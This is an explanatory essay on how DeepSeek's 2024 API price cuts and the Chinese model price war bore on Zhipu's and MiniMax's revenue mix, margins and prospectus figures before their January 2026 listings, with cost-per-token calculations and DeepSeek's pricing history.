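# How DeepSeek's price cuts affected the businesses of Zhipu and MiniMax before their January 2026 listings

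## How Zhipu and MiniMax earned money before the price war

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code, as well as models for images, video and speech. Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax's a day later, making them the first companies of their kind to go public anywhere. The price war began in May 2024, when another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, started selling access to its DeepSeek-V2 model at a small fraction of the usual Chinese price, and Alibaba, ByteDance and others cut their own prices.

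According to a common account, this price war explains what the two companies were selling by the time they listed. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) puts this most bluntly, describing a 92% collapse in prices "forcing both to pivot business models before IPO". The 92% figure rests on unnamed "pricing data". By this account, Zhipu relied more on installing models on customers' own computers, which brought in 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. MiniMax turned to consumer apps, which brought in 71% of its revenue in the first nine months of that year. Zhipu's later, cheap subscription for programmers fits the same account.

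An earlier account, OODA Loop's *Chinese AI start-ups overhaul business models after DeepSeek's success*, summarises a Financial Times report and names a somewhat different cause, the widespread adoption of DeepSeek's technology across China. It describes Zhipu as building up its enterprise sales in response. This is not quite a claim about prices, because a company that installs DeepSeek's model on its own machines never pays DeepSeek's price for access.

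The common account is that the collapse in prices made Zhipu and MiniMax pivot to on-premise contracts and consumer apps. For that to be true, these businesses should have started after May 2024, or at least grown because selling access to models had stopped paying. If both businesses already existed and the main change was that access earned less, the companies did not pivot.

### Three ways to buy a model

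Consider an insurance company, invented along with all its prices, that handles 20,000 claims a month and wants a model to summarise each one.

The insurer could leave the model on the seller's servers and have its own software send claims and receive summaries through an API. Sellers usually bill API use by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If each claim and its summary total 5,000 tokens, 20,000 claims a month use 100 million tokens, which cost 5,000 yuan at 50 yuan per million. The 50 yuan is the list price, which the seller publishes. Discounts, free models and lower rates for text the model has already processed can bring the average payment well below that.

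If the insurer does not want medical records to leave the building, it can buy an on-premise deployment, in which the seller's engineers install the model on the insurer's own computers for a contract fee of, say, 2 million yuan. According to the brokerage KGI (2026), a company that runs a model on its own servers pays no token fees, but it faces a high initial hardware bill and needs an engineering team for upkeep. A company that buys access instead needs no hardware and leaves maintenance and upgrades to the provider.

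The insurer might instead buy its 30 programmers a coding subscription at 100 yuan each per month. The monthly bill is 3,000 yuan however much they use the model, up to the seller's limit. The seller makes a good profit on light users but can lose money on heavy ones.

These arrangements differ most in their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers but before research, marketing and administration. If the seller earns 5,000 yuan a month in API revenue from the insurer and spends 3,000 yuan on computing to process its claims, its gross margin is 40%. If a rival forces the seller to halve its price, revenue drops to 2,500 yuan while computing still costs 3,000, and the margin falls to minus 20%. Selling more tokens at that price increases the loss, so the seller has to find cheaper computing or a customer who will pay more.

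A price war can also affect on-premise contracts, but it does so slowly, through bargaining. If the engineers' time and other direct costs come to 700,000 yuan, the seller keeps 65% of the fee, and the insurer pays to run the model from then on. Halving the token price elsewhere doesn't change a signed contract. It may well matter at the next negotiation, though, because the insurer could get the same summaries through an API for 30,000 yuan a year, or install a model with open weights (one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run) and pay its maker nothing.

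Revenue from the three kinds of sale is also recorded at different times. Zhipu and MiniMax both record API revenue as customers use the service and spread subscription revenue over the subscription period. Zhipu records revenue from an on-premise contract only when the customer accepts the finished installation. A few large installations accepted in December can therefore make the first half of the year look weak and the second half strong, even if demand hasn't changed.

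### Two companies with different customers

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, came out of the computer science department of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. According to China Innovation Watch, its co-founders Tang Jie and Li Juanzi built it around their academic research. It opened the platform where it sells its models in 2021, and in 2022 it released GLM-130B, its first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters, with open weights. Global Neighbours' *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* reports 25 million users for its chatbot app and quotes its chief executive, Zhang Peng, on the company's ambition to become China's version of OpenAI in both business and consumer markets. But its paying customers were mostly institutions, including state-owned companies and public bodies. It was China's largest independent developer of general-purpose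 models by 2024 revenue, and the second largest overall, according to a notice from its lawyers, Linklaters, published by Conventus Law.

Zhipu calls its whole offering Model-as-a-Service, or MaaS. CGTN (2026) lists API calls, subscriptions and "localized deployment" as parts of the MaaS platform, which matches Zhipu's accounts, where all revenue passes through the platform, including revenue from on-premise contracts. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* describes MaaS as similar to ordinary business software, "with API calls at the center". This may be where Zhipu hoped to go, but it is a very inaccurate description of its revenue before the price war. Many later reports use MaaS to mean only the API business, so readers need to know which sense is meant before they can interpret a claim that MaaS is growing. It is more useful to divide the business into Zhipu's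 two reporting segments, on-premise deployment and cloud-based deployment. The cloud segment covers the models that Zhipu hosts for its customers and sells by use or by subscription.

MiniMax is younger than Zhipu. Liu (2025), in *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, dates its start to December 2021, while a company profile on Caproasia gives early 2022. Its founder, Yan Junjie, had been a vice president at SenseTime, an established Chinese AI company. MiniMax set out to build multimodal models, which handle sound and images as well as text, and put them into its own apps from the beginning. Its first app, a role-play app called Glow, came out in 2022, well before DeepSeek-V2. By 2023 its main app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, let people talk with invented characters.

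MiniMax reports its revenue in two lines. The first, AI-native products, consists of its own apps, which earn money from subscriptions, top-ups (credits that users buy in the app) and, from 2024, advertising. The second, "Open Platform and other AI-based enterprise services", covers MiniMax's API (the Open Platform), computing capacity reserved for particular customers, and licences that let customers run MiniMax's models in their own systems. These licences are close to what Zhipu would call on-premise deployment, so MiniMax's enterprise line is only roughly comparable to Zhipu's cloud segment.

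By the time of the listings, observers commonly distinguished between two business routes. *AI prowess redefining business niches* (Cheng, 2026) describes one that sells capabilities to enterprises and governments and another that leans toward consumer applications. This description does not establish when the routes diverged.

### What the prospectuses disclose

Before 2025, outsiders could hardly have checked how Zhipu and MiniMax earned money, because both companies were private and had no duty to publish accounts. Securities laws generally require a company to issue a long prospectus before it offers shares to the public, and ChinaTalk calls Zhipu's and MiniMax's prospectuses "gold mines of information".

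Both companies listed under Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's rules, a route for technology companies that cannot meet the ordinary financial tests. Their listing documents nonetheless break down revenue, direct costs, gross margin and the largest customers' share of revenue, starting in 2022. Zhipu's figures run to the end of June 2025 and MiniMax's to the end of September. Each company's figures are calculated the same way throughout and cover more than two years before DeepSeek's price cut and more than one year after it, so they can be used to test the cut's effect. MiniMax also gives the number of users and paying users for each product.

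The companies published near-final drafts in December 2025, after their hearings at the exchange. Zhipu, under its company name Knowledge Atlas Technology, warned at the time that its application had not yet been approved, and both drafts leave the terms of the share offer blank. Zhipu's final prospectus is dated 30 December, and MiniMax filed its own a day later, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). The historical figures in the drafts seem not to have changed since. Zhipu's final prospectus has the same gross margins for every period, and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeats the 2023 revenue, the gross loss and the year-end deficits.

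These prospectuses provide limited evidence about the price war. Their summaries give revenue by business line but not the price per token or the number of tokens sold, so a fall in price can look the same as a fall in use. The figures cover full or partial years, and the price cut came in the middle of 2024, so the full-year figures for 2024 combine sales from before and after it. The figures are also more reliable than the explanations that accompany them, because a prospectus is meant to attract investors and management may describe a business model it arrived at by accident as a deliberate plan.

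### The 2023 baseline

The last full year before the price war was 2023. The dollar figures for Zhipu are converted at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, roughly that year's average.

| 2023 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB124.5 million ($17.5 million) | $3.46 million |
| Larger line | On-premise deployment, 90.4% | Open Platform and other enterprise services, 78.1% |
| Smaller line | Cloud-based deployment, 9.6% | AI-native products, 21.9% |
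| Gross margin | 64.6% | −24.7% |
| Research and development | RMB528.9 million ($74.5 million) | $70.0 million |
| Five largest customers' share of revenue | 61.5% | 60.5% |

Zhipu and MiniMax spent about the same on research, but Zhipu had five times the revenue. Neither came close to covering its costs. Zhipu had a good gross margin, but it spent more than four times its revenue on research alone.

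Zhipu relied on on-premise deployment before the price war. It brought in 95.5% of revenue in 2022 and 90.4% in 2023, both higher than the 85% that China Innovation Watch presents as the outcome of a pivot to on-premise work. In 2023, Zhipu's gross margin was 68.2% on on-premise revenue and 31.0% on cloud revenue, so on-premise contracts supplied about 95% of its gross profit. Zhipu therefore had a strong reason to prefer these contracts before DeepSeek cut its prices. These figures don't show how Zhipu would have developed without the cuts. It may have been counting on growth in its cloud business, which brought in RMB11.9 million ($1.7 million) in 2023, and a later price collapse could have spoiled that plan without affecting the 2023 figures.

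MiniMax's enterprise business in 2023 consisted of a handful of deals and a small API business. Together they brought in $2.7 million, nearly four-fifths of the company's revenue that year, though by 2025 its apps brought in more. Some 13,000 accounts had made API calls by the end of 2023, but MiniMax counts only about 100 as paying, meaning that they used at least $50 worth. It puts their average spending at $27,020. That average is the revenue of the whole enterprise line divided by 100, so it includes licences and custom work, and a few large customers also skew it. The company's largest customer paid about $1.3 million, and the top five together paid $2.1 million. Those five were almost certainly enterprise customers, since app users paid about $6 each. If all five were among the 100, the other 95 or so paid an average of about $6,400.

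MiniMax's apps Talkie and Xingye had reached 10.4 million users by the end of 2023, with 2.9 million active in an average month. Only 119,700 people paid, bringing in $758,000, about $594,000 of it from subscriptions and the rest from top-ups. The apps had no advertising revenue yet. MiniMax as a whole took in $3.46 million that year and spent $4.3 million serving its customers, so it was losing money even before research and marketing costs, while Chinese API prices were still high.

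MiniMax also spent $22.8 million on selling and distribution in 2023, more than six times its revenue. Selling to a hundred paying API customers would hardly have required that much, so most of it probably went on finding users for the apps. If so, MiniMax was already counting on consumers for growth at least four months before DeepSeek-V2 went on sale.

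## Why DeepSeek could charge so little

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek began selling access to DeepSeek-V2 through its API at RMB1 ($0.14) per million input tokens, the text a customer sends, and RMB2 per million output tokens, the text the model writes. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, was charging RMB120 per million tokens for its top model, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. If nine-tenths of the insurer's 100 million monthly tokens were claims going in and one-tenth were summaries coming out, DeepSeek would have charged it RMB110 a month.

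DeepSeek belonged to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm and owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. High-Flyer might have been subsidizing DeepSeek's low price, in which case Zhipu and MiniMax could hope the subsidy would end. But if DeepSeek-V2 cost less to run, the price could last, and companies with costlier models would have to catch up on engineering or lose money on each sale.

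### How DeepSeek-V2 saved computing

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers set through training. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek's previous large model, DeepSeek 67B, worked this way with 67 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion but uses only some of them for each token, through a design called mixture-of-experts. Most of its parameters are in small sub-networks called experts. Nearly every layer has 160 experts, from which a routing step picks six for each token, and two more that process every token. According to DeepSeek's technical report on the model, 21 billion parameters are active per token, which is 9% of the total and less than a third of the number DeepSeek 67B used.

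Using only some of the experts for each token saves arithmetic but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so all 236 billion parameters have to stay loaded, and at one byte each they fill about three 80-gigabyte chips. The design favours large API sellers because they can spread the cost of those chips over thousands of simultaneous users, which a company running the model for one office can't do.

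The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. It generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including the customer's input. To avoid reprocessing that text at every step, the server stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value contains the information the model takes from that token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Each conversation needs its own cache, which grows with every token.

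The cache limits how many customers can share a chip, and sharing lowers the cost of each token. To generate a token, a chip must fetch parameters from its memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. With batching, the chip generates tokens for many customers at once, so it can fetch a set of parameters once and use it for several of them. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains in its *InferenceX Articles* that the total number of tokens a chip produces per second largely determines the cost of each one, but raising that total usually means each user gets an answer more slowly.

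DeepSeek addressed the cache problem with multi-head latent attention. A standard model processes earlier text with many parallel units, called heads, and stores a separate key and value for each. DeepSeek-V2 instead stores one much shorter set of numbers per token in each layer. It learns during training how to compress the information into this set and use it in place of the full keys and values. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts the memory needed at 5–13% of the standard design's. DeepSeek's technical report compares the model with DeepSeek 67B instead and reports a cache 93.3% smaller, partly because each number is stored less precisely.

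DeepSeek's later figures allow a rough conversion into bytes. Its September 2026 model, V4.1 Flash, needs about 890 bytes of cache per token, which the model card hosted by the cloud company DeepInfra lists as a 437-fold reduction from DeepSeek's first model. The first model therefore needed about 389,000 bytes per token, and DeepSeek-V2 about 26,000. A 10,000-token conversation would take up 3.9 gigabytes on the first model and 0.26 on DeepSeek-V2. A server with 40 gigabytes to spare could hold 10 such conversations with the first model and about 150 with DeepSeek-V2.

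According to the technical report, DeepSeek-V2 could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens per second as DeepSeek 67B. On a server with eight H800 chips, the export version of Nvidia's H100, it generated more than 50,000 tokens per second.

### From chip rental to a price per token

To find the lowest price that covers its computing costs, an API seller can divide the hourly cost of a server by the number of tokens it sells in that hour. The following example uses DeepSeek-V2's maximum speed, with these assumptions:

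- Each chip costs $2 an hour to rent. DeepSeek itself used this figure in 2025, when Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, put long-term rental of the similar H100 at about $1.75 to $2.50.
- A dollar is worth 7.2 yuan.
- The server only writes output, and the seller has no other costs.

Renting a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour. At 50,000 tokens per second, it generates 180 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.089, or RMB0.64, if the server always runs at full capacity. If customers use only half of that capacity, the rent stays the same and the cost per token doubles. The last column shows the same calculation for a model that is 5.76 times slower, as DeepSeek 67B was.

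| Share of capacity used | Cost per million output tokens, DeepSeek-V2 | Cost per million output tokens, slower model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | RMB0.64 | RMB3.69 |
| 50% | RMB1.28 | RMB7.37 |
| 25% | RMB2.56 | RMB14.75 |

At RMB2 per million tokens, DeepSeek-V2 breaks even when customers use 32% of the server's capacity. The slower DeepSeek 67B loses money at that price even when the server is full. A competitor with a model like that could therefore match DeepSeek's price only at a loss.

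A KrASIA article translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr gives a similar result. It puts High-Flyer's maximum revenue at $35.4 per server per hour, with a gross margin above 70%. The $35.4 is probably profit rather than revenue, because 180 million tokens at RMB2 per million bring in RMB360, or $50, and subtracting about $15 for the server leaves $35.

Both calculations are a best case, because a server reaches its top speed only with very large batches, and customers may not accept the wait. In early 2025 DeepSeek published speeds from its live service in *open-infra-index*, its guide to the software it had released. By then it was running larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and a server generating output produced 14,800 tokens per second. At that speed, a million output tokens cost about RMB2.2 even on a full server. But DeepSeek also charges for input, which a server processed much faster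 in the same data, at 73,700 tokens per second, so a fair test of whether it sold below cost has to count both input and output.

### Whether DeepSeek sold below cost

In the July 2024 interview, Liang denied that DeepSeek subsidised its prices or sought exorbitant profits, and said the price left "just a small profit margin above costs". He said DeepSeek cut the price because its costs had dropped while it was exploring new model designs, and because he thought AI should be affordable to everyone. He said that winning users was not the main purpose and that the strength of competitors' reactions surprised him. He said the big companies' costs were much higher than DeepSeek's, so he had not expected them to match its price at a loss.

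Liang, as the founder, has an obvious interest in saying this, but his claim is consistent with the estimated 70% margin, which assumes full servers. In the example above, if customers use only 40% of capacity, a million output tokens cost RMB1.60 to generate and the margin falls to 20%, which Liang may consider small.

DeepSeek published stronger evidence in March 2025, covering 24 hours of its service from 27 to 28 February. The service used an average of about 227 servers, which cost $87,072 for the day at $2 per chip-hour. They processed 608 billion input tokens, including 342 billion from repeated text that DeepSeek had already stored, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At the prices of R1, DeepSeek's model for step-by-step reasoning, these tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek reported a "cost profit margin" (profit divided by cost) of 545%, which is equivalent to a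 gross margin of about 85%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than that, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the reasons: V3 cost much less than R1, people used the website and app for free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. But because DeepSeek published the token counts, we can work out what the same day's traffic would have earned at other prices.

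| Prices applied to all of the day's traffic | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | $562,000 | 85% |
| V3, from 9 February 2025 | $281,000 | 69% |
| V3, until 8 February 2025 (same as V2) | $88,000 | 1% |

Until three weeks before that day, DeepSeek was selling V3 at V2's prices as an introductory offer. The last row suggests that those prices almost exactly matched V3's costs. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, while V2 uses only 21 billion. Unless DeepSeek ran its servers much less efficiently in 2024, the same prices probably left a modest profit on V2, which fits what Liang said.

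A much higher figure, an 82.9% gross margin on API sales, comes from a report in The Information, an American technology publication. *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (26 August 2026) relied on two anonymous people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances, not on published accounts. 虎嗅's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2 September 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, then used the figure to compare DeepSeek with Zhipu. The figure covers January to July 2026, so we can't use it to tell what DeepSeek earned on V2 two years earlier, but it suggests that DeepSeek's API was very profitable before the company raised its prices that August.

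In the same report, DeepSeek's gross margin across the whole company was only 44.6%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*. On revenue of RMB475 million ($71 million), that means direct costs of about RMB263 million. Even if all the revenue came from the API, an 82.9% margin would mean API costs of only RMB81 million. At least RMB182 million must have gone on something else, most likely the free chatbot. DeepSeek runs both services on similar models, so the API margin also depends on how it divides the cost of shared servers between paying and free users.

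In October 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash and reported that, at its off-peak prices, the model processed $38 worth of tokens per chip per hour. The equivalent for the February 2025 traffic, at R1's much higher prices, was about $13. Both figures are theoretical. *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, notes that DeepSeek did not fully disclose the hardware, the costs or the share of paid traffic behind the new figure. But if chips rent for $2 to $4 an hour, DeepSeek could leave most of that capacity unsold or give it away and still cover the rent.

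DeepSeek probably covered its computing costs from the start, though only narrowly until February 2025. It did not earn enough to pay for its research as well. According to The Information's sources, it lost RMB935 million in 2025 and another RMB715 million in the first seven months of 2026. High-Flyer paid for research in the early years, and Liang said in the 2024 interview that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Zhipu and MiniMax had no hedge fund behind them, so they had to persuade outside investors to fund their research, and those investors would want to see growing revenue.

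### DeepSeek's prices since 2024

DeepSeek has cut and raised its prices since V2. The table gives its main list prices in yuan per million tokens. Cached input is text that DeepSeek has recently processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Where there are two prices, the lower one applies off-peak and the higher one during Chinese working hours.

| Date | Model | Cached input | New input | Output |
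|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| August 2024 | V2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| January 2025 | R1 | about 1 | about 4 | about 16 |
| February 2025 | V3 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Pro | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 27 April 2026 | V4-Flash | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| May 2026 | V4-Pro | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| August 2026 | V4-Flash | 0.05 / 0.1 | 1.5 / 3 | 4.5 / 9 |
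| August 2026 | V4-Pro | 0.15 / 0.3 | 4.5 / 9 | 13.5 / 27 |
| September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | 0.02 / 0.04 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 8 |

The first price cut after V2 came from caching. In August 2024 DeepSeek began saving the processed form of customers' input on hard disks, which cost far less than chip memory (DeepSeek, 2024). When a customer sent the same text again, DeepSeek could retrieve the saved version instead of processing the text again, and it charged a tenth of the normal input price. The small key-value cache also helped, because there was less to store for each token.

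DeepSeek first raised its prices six months later, when the introductory offer on V3 ended. It doubled the price of new input and quadrupled the price of output (TechNode, *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates*, 2025). By then R1 had made the company famous worldwide, and it could charge more. V3's new output price was still one-fifteenth of what Baidu charged for its top model in May 2024.

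DeepSeek's prices rose and fell again in September 2025. Its *Important Update* (2025), an email to customers, announced that night-time discounts would end and that new input would cost $0.56 per million tokens, about twice V3's price. Later that month, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut its API prices by more than half. V3.2-Exp draws on only selected earlier parts of a long text. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*, this made reading input about 3.5 times cheaper and writing output six to seven times cheaper at 128,000 tokens.

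V4-Pro was expensive by DeepSeek's standards when it came out in April 2026. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek-V4 Unveiled*, DeepSeek attributed its limited capacity to a shortage of high-end chips and expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems arrived later in the year. But three days after the launch, it offered developers a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro and cut the price of cached input on all its models to a tenth of what it had been, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) reported.

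On 22 May DeepSeek made the discount permanent. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) highlights the timing. DeepSeek was about to take outside money for the first time, and a cheap flagship model would bring in the users that investors like to see. Efficiency alone can hardly explain a 75% cut to a model that was a few days old and short of chips. Liang's 2024 explanation, that DeepSeek priced its models slightly above cost, does not fit this cut well.

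In August 2026 DeepSeek raised prices much more sharply than before. The largest increase, 1,100%, was for V4-Pro's cached input at peak hours, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). The price of the same model's output rose from RMB6 to RMB27. For V4-Flash, *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives peak-hour increases of 200% to 400% and describes them as part of an effort to raise revenue. In its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek said that charging more at busy times would spread demand more evenly. The two reasons are compatible, because an idle server costs as much as a busy one, and a company that moves some daytime demand to the night can serve more customers with the same chips. Even after the increase, DeepSeek charged less than some of its main competitors, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*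 (Rai, 2026).

Less than a month later, DeepSeek cut prices again with V4.1 Flash. The model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion to read each input token and 16 billion to write each output token. Its cache takes up a quarter as much chip memory as its predecessor's. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) said it was passing the savings on to customers. It had planned to retire V4-Pro and send its requests to the cheaper V4.1 Flash, but kept it on sale at the August prices after customers objected. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash in October without changing its price.

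Whether DeepSeek's API became cheaper between May 2024 and September 2026 depends on what the customer uses it for. The insurer sends new claims every month and can reuse very little text. Its bill would have risen from RMB110 to RMB130 if it ran the job at night, or to RMB260 during working hours, though for a far better model. A coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, resends much of the same code and instructions at each one. In estimating V4.1 Flash's margins, one outside analyst assumed that 97% of tokens were cached input, 2% new input and 1% output, as 龙 reported in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. With that mix, a million tokens cost RMB1.01 on V2 in May 2024 and about RMB0.08 on V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices.

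## How the price war spread and whether prices fell 92%

Zhipu cut its prices before any of China's big internet companies did. On 11 May 2024, five days after DeepSeek-V2 went on sale, Zhipu cut the price of GLM-3-Turbo, its entry-level model, from RMB5 to RMB1 per million tokens, which matched DeepSeek's price for input. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced prices for its Doubao models on 15 May, and the lowest were below RMB1. Alibaba undercut ByteDance's main model on 21 May, and Baidu made two models free four hours later. Tencent and iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, followed the next day.

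The table shows list prices in yuan per million tokens, with input before output. 陈 and 王 (2024) compiled the May prices for the brokerage Tebon Securities in *从技术路径，纵观国产大模型逆袭之路*. The December price comes from Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs* (2025), and the old price in that row is calculated from the size of the cut.

| Date in 2024 | Seller | Model | Old price | New price | Change |
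|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo | 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | −80% / −80% |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao-pro-32k | none | 0.8 / 2 | first price |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long | 20 / 20 | 0.5 / 2 | −97.5% / −90% |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Max | 120 / 120 | 40 / 120 | −67% / 0% |
| 21 May | Baidu | ERNIE Speed | 4 / 8 | free | −100% |
| 21 May | Baidu | ERNIE Lite | 3 / 6 | free | −100% |
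| 21 May | Baidu | ERNIE 4.0 | 120 / 120 | 120 / 120 | 0% |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-pro | 100 / 100 | 30 / 100 | −70% / 0% |
| 22 May | Tencent | Hunyuan-lite | 8 / 8 | free | −100% |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Spark Lite | 18 / 18 | free | −100% |
| 31 December | Alibaba | Qwen-VL-Max | about 20 (input) | 3 (input) | −85% |

The largest cuts were mostly on light models, and several flagships kept their old prices. Zhipu's flagship, GLM-4, stayed at RMB100 per million tokens, a hundred times the new price of GLM-3-Turbo (王 and 王, 2024, *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析*). In June Zhipu released a new version of GLM-4 at the same price.

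ByteDance advertised Doubao-pro as 99.3% cheaper than the industry norm. According to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024), ByteDance was comparing it with an Alibaba flagship model priced at RMB120. Compared with GLM-3-Turbo after Zhipu's cut, Doubao-pro was only 20% cheaper for input and twice as expensive for output.

Alibaba's 85% cut in December applied only to a model that interprets images. It was the company's third round of cuts that year, after May and September, and the new price matched the RMB3 that ByteDance had announced earlier in December for a new Doubao model.

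Lower prices brought more use. 陈 and 王 cite a Chinese press report that use of the main models at Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance grew between several-fold and more than tenfold in the month after the cuts. Growth of that size would have kept revenue from Qwen-Max steady, but not revenue from Qwen-Long. The insurer from the earlier example, with 90 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month, would have paid RMB2,000 for Qwen-Long before the cut and RMB65 after it. To earn the same revenue from customers like this, Alibaba had to sell about 31 times as many tokens.

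### Why cloud companies could give models away

Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance all run cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, storage and software. A customer that builds a product around a cloud company's model will probably also pay that company to store its data. KrASIA describes the models as a "storefront" for these other services. The price war did not change what Baidu's platform charged for adapting a model to a customer's own data, deploying it, evaluating it and managing the data. 王 and 王 found that customers still paid for these services by use, although calls to the light models were free.

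Suppose the insurer also rents storage and computing for RMB40,000 a month, of which the cloud company keeps RMB10,000 after direct costs. If summarising the claims costs the cloud company RMB3,000 in computing, it can do that work for free and still make RMB7,000. An independent developer with the same computing costs and no storage to sell would lose RMB3,000 doing the same work for free.

Alibaba had reason to want more cloud customers in May 2024. Wallstreetcn reported that its cloud revenue had grown only 3% in the latest quarter, to RMB25.6 billion, and that management had promised a return to double-digit growth. China's telecom operators were also competing with the internet companies for cloud business, according to Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024). Alibaba's cloud revenue for that quarter was about 200 times Zhipu's revenue for all of 2023,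 so Alibaba could lose money on Qwen for a long time with little visible effect on its accounts.

None of this proves that the cloud companies sold at a loss. *大模型为何纷纷降价* (吴 and 崔, 2024) reports that Tan Dai, the head of ByteDance's cloud unit, said technical improvements had made the low prices possible and that the prices were not just a subsidy. DeepSeek's own costs make his claim believable for an efficient model. But a price of zero can't cover any costs, and the companies didn't publish their costs per token.

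Most independent developers stayed out of the price war. Moonshot, Baichuan and 01.AI, three start-ups that competed with Zhipu and MiniMax, kept their list prices. Lee Kai-Fu, who runs 01.AI, said a price war would leave everyone worse off, and went on charging RMB20 for his best model. *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (Zheng, 2024) reported that Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, said start-ups had to find other business models because they had no cloud business to bring customers to. This is close to the common account of Zhipu and MiniMax, but Fu was making a prediction in May 2024, without figures from either company.

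王 and 王 thought start-ups would suffer whether or not they cut prices, because they would either run short of cash for research or lose customers to cheaper rivals. Zhang Yi, an analyst whom 吴 and 崔 interviewed, argued that the models had become so similar that fundraising would decide which companies survived, and that investors would look at the number of users. A start-up could therefore have a reason to sell cheaply even when the sales earned nothing.

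Zhipu cut the price of its entry-level model, GLM-3-Turbo, but not of its flagship, GLM-4. It also gave each new customer 25 million free tokens. These were worth RMB25 at GLM-3-Turbo's new price, so they were a cheap way to attract developers who might later want GLM-4.

### Where the 92% figure comes from

According to China Innovation Watch, the average price of Chinese AI models fell 92% between May 2024 and January 2025. The newsletter does not name its data source, list the models or give the weights behind the average. The figure cannot be tied to any public price series.

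The newsletter's other prices seem unreliable. It says Alibaba cut Qwen from $1.10 to $0.07 per million tokens within days of DeepSeek's launch, but it seems to have combined the prices of two models. The $0.07 is the new input price of Qwen-Long, which had cost RMB20, or about $2.80. The $1.10 matches the old price of Qwen-Turbo, RMB8.

One published estimate does show typical Chinese prices falling by about that much, from RMB20 per million tokens in the first half of 2024 to RMB1.5 in the second half, or 92.5%. China Innovation Watch doesn't cite this estimate, which gives no method or list of models. RMB20 was the price of a mid-range model such as Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, not of a flagship. The estimate also shows prices falling from RMB300 to RMB20 over the previous year, which would make the drop in late 2024 look like part of a longer trend.

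A more reputable source, the research firm Gartner's *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), reported that several Chinese companies had cut API prices by more than 90%. The table of May prices supports this figure, which describes the largest cuts rather than the average. Fang and colleagues expected the cuts to have very little effect on business customers in the short term, because most were only starting to use the technology and couldn't quickly change how they deployed it. In the longer term, they expected cheap APIs to move companies from their own machines to the cloud. Zhipu is commonly said to have responded to the same cuts by moving the other way, toward customers' own machines.

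The average below is calculated from the prices that 陈 and 王 collected and GLM-4's unchanged price. It uses the insurer's mix of nine input tokens to one output token and gives each model equal weight. It covers the five companies in the table that had earlier prices to cut: Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek.

| What is averaged | Fall in list price, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| The cheapest model of each company before the cuts | 90% |
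| The flagship of each company | 25% |
| All 17 of the companies' models | 58% |
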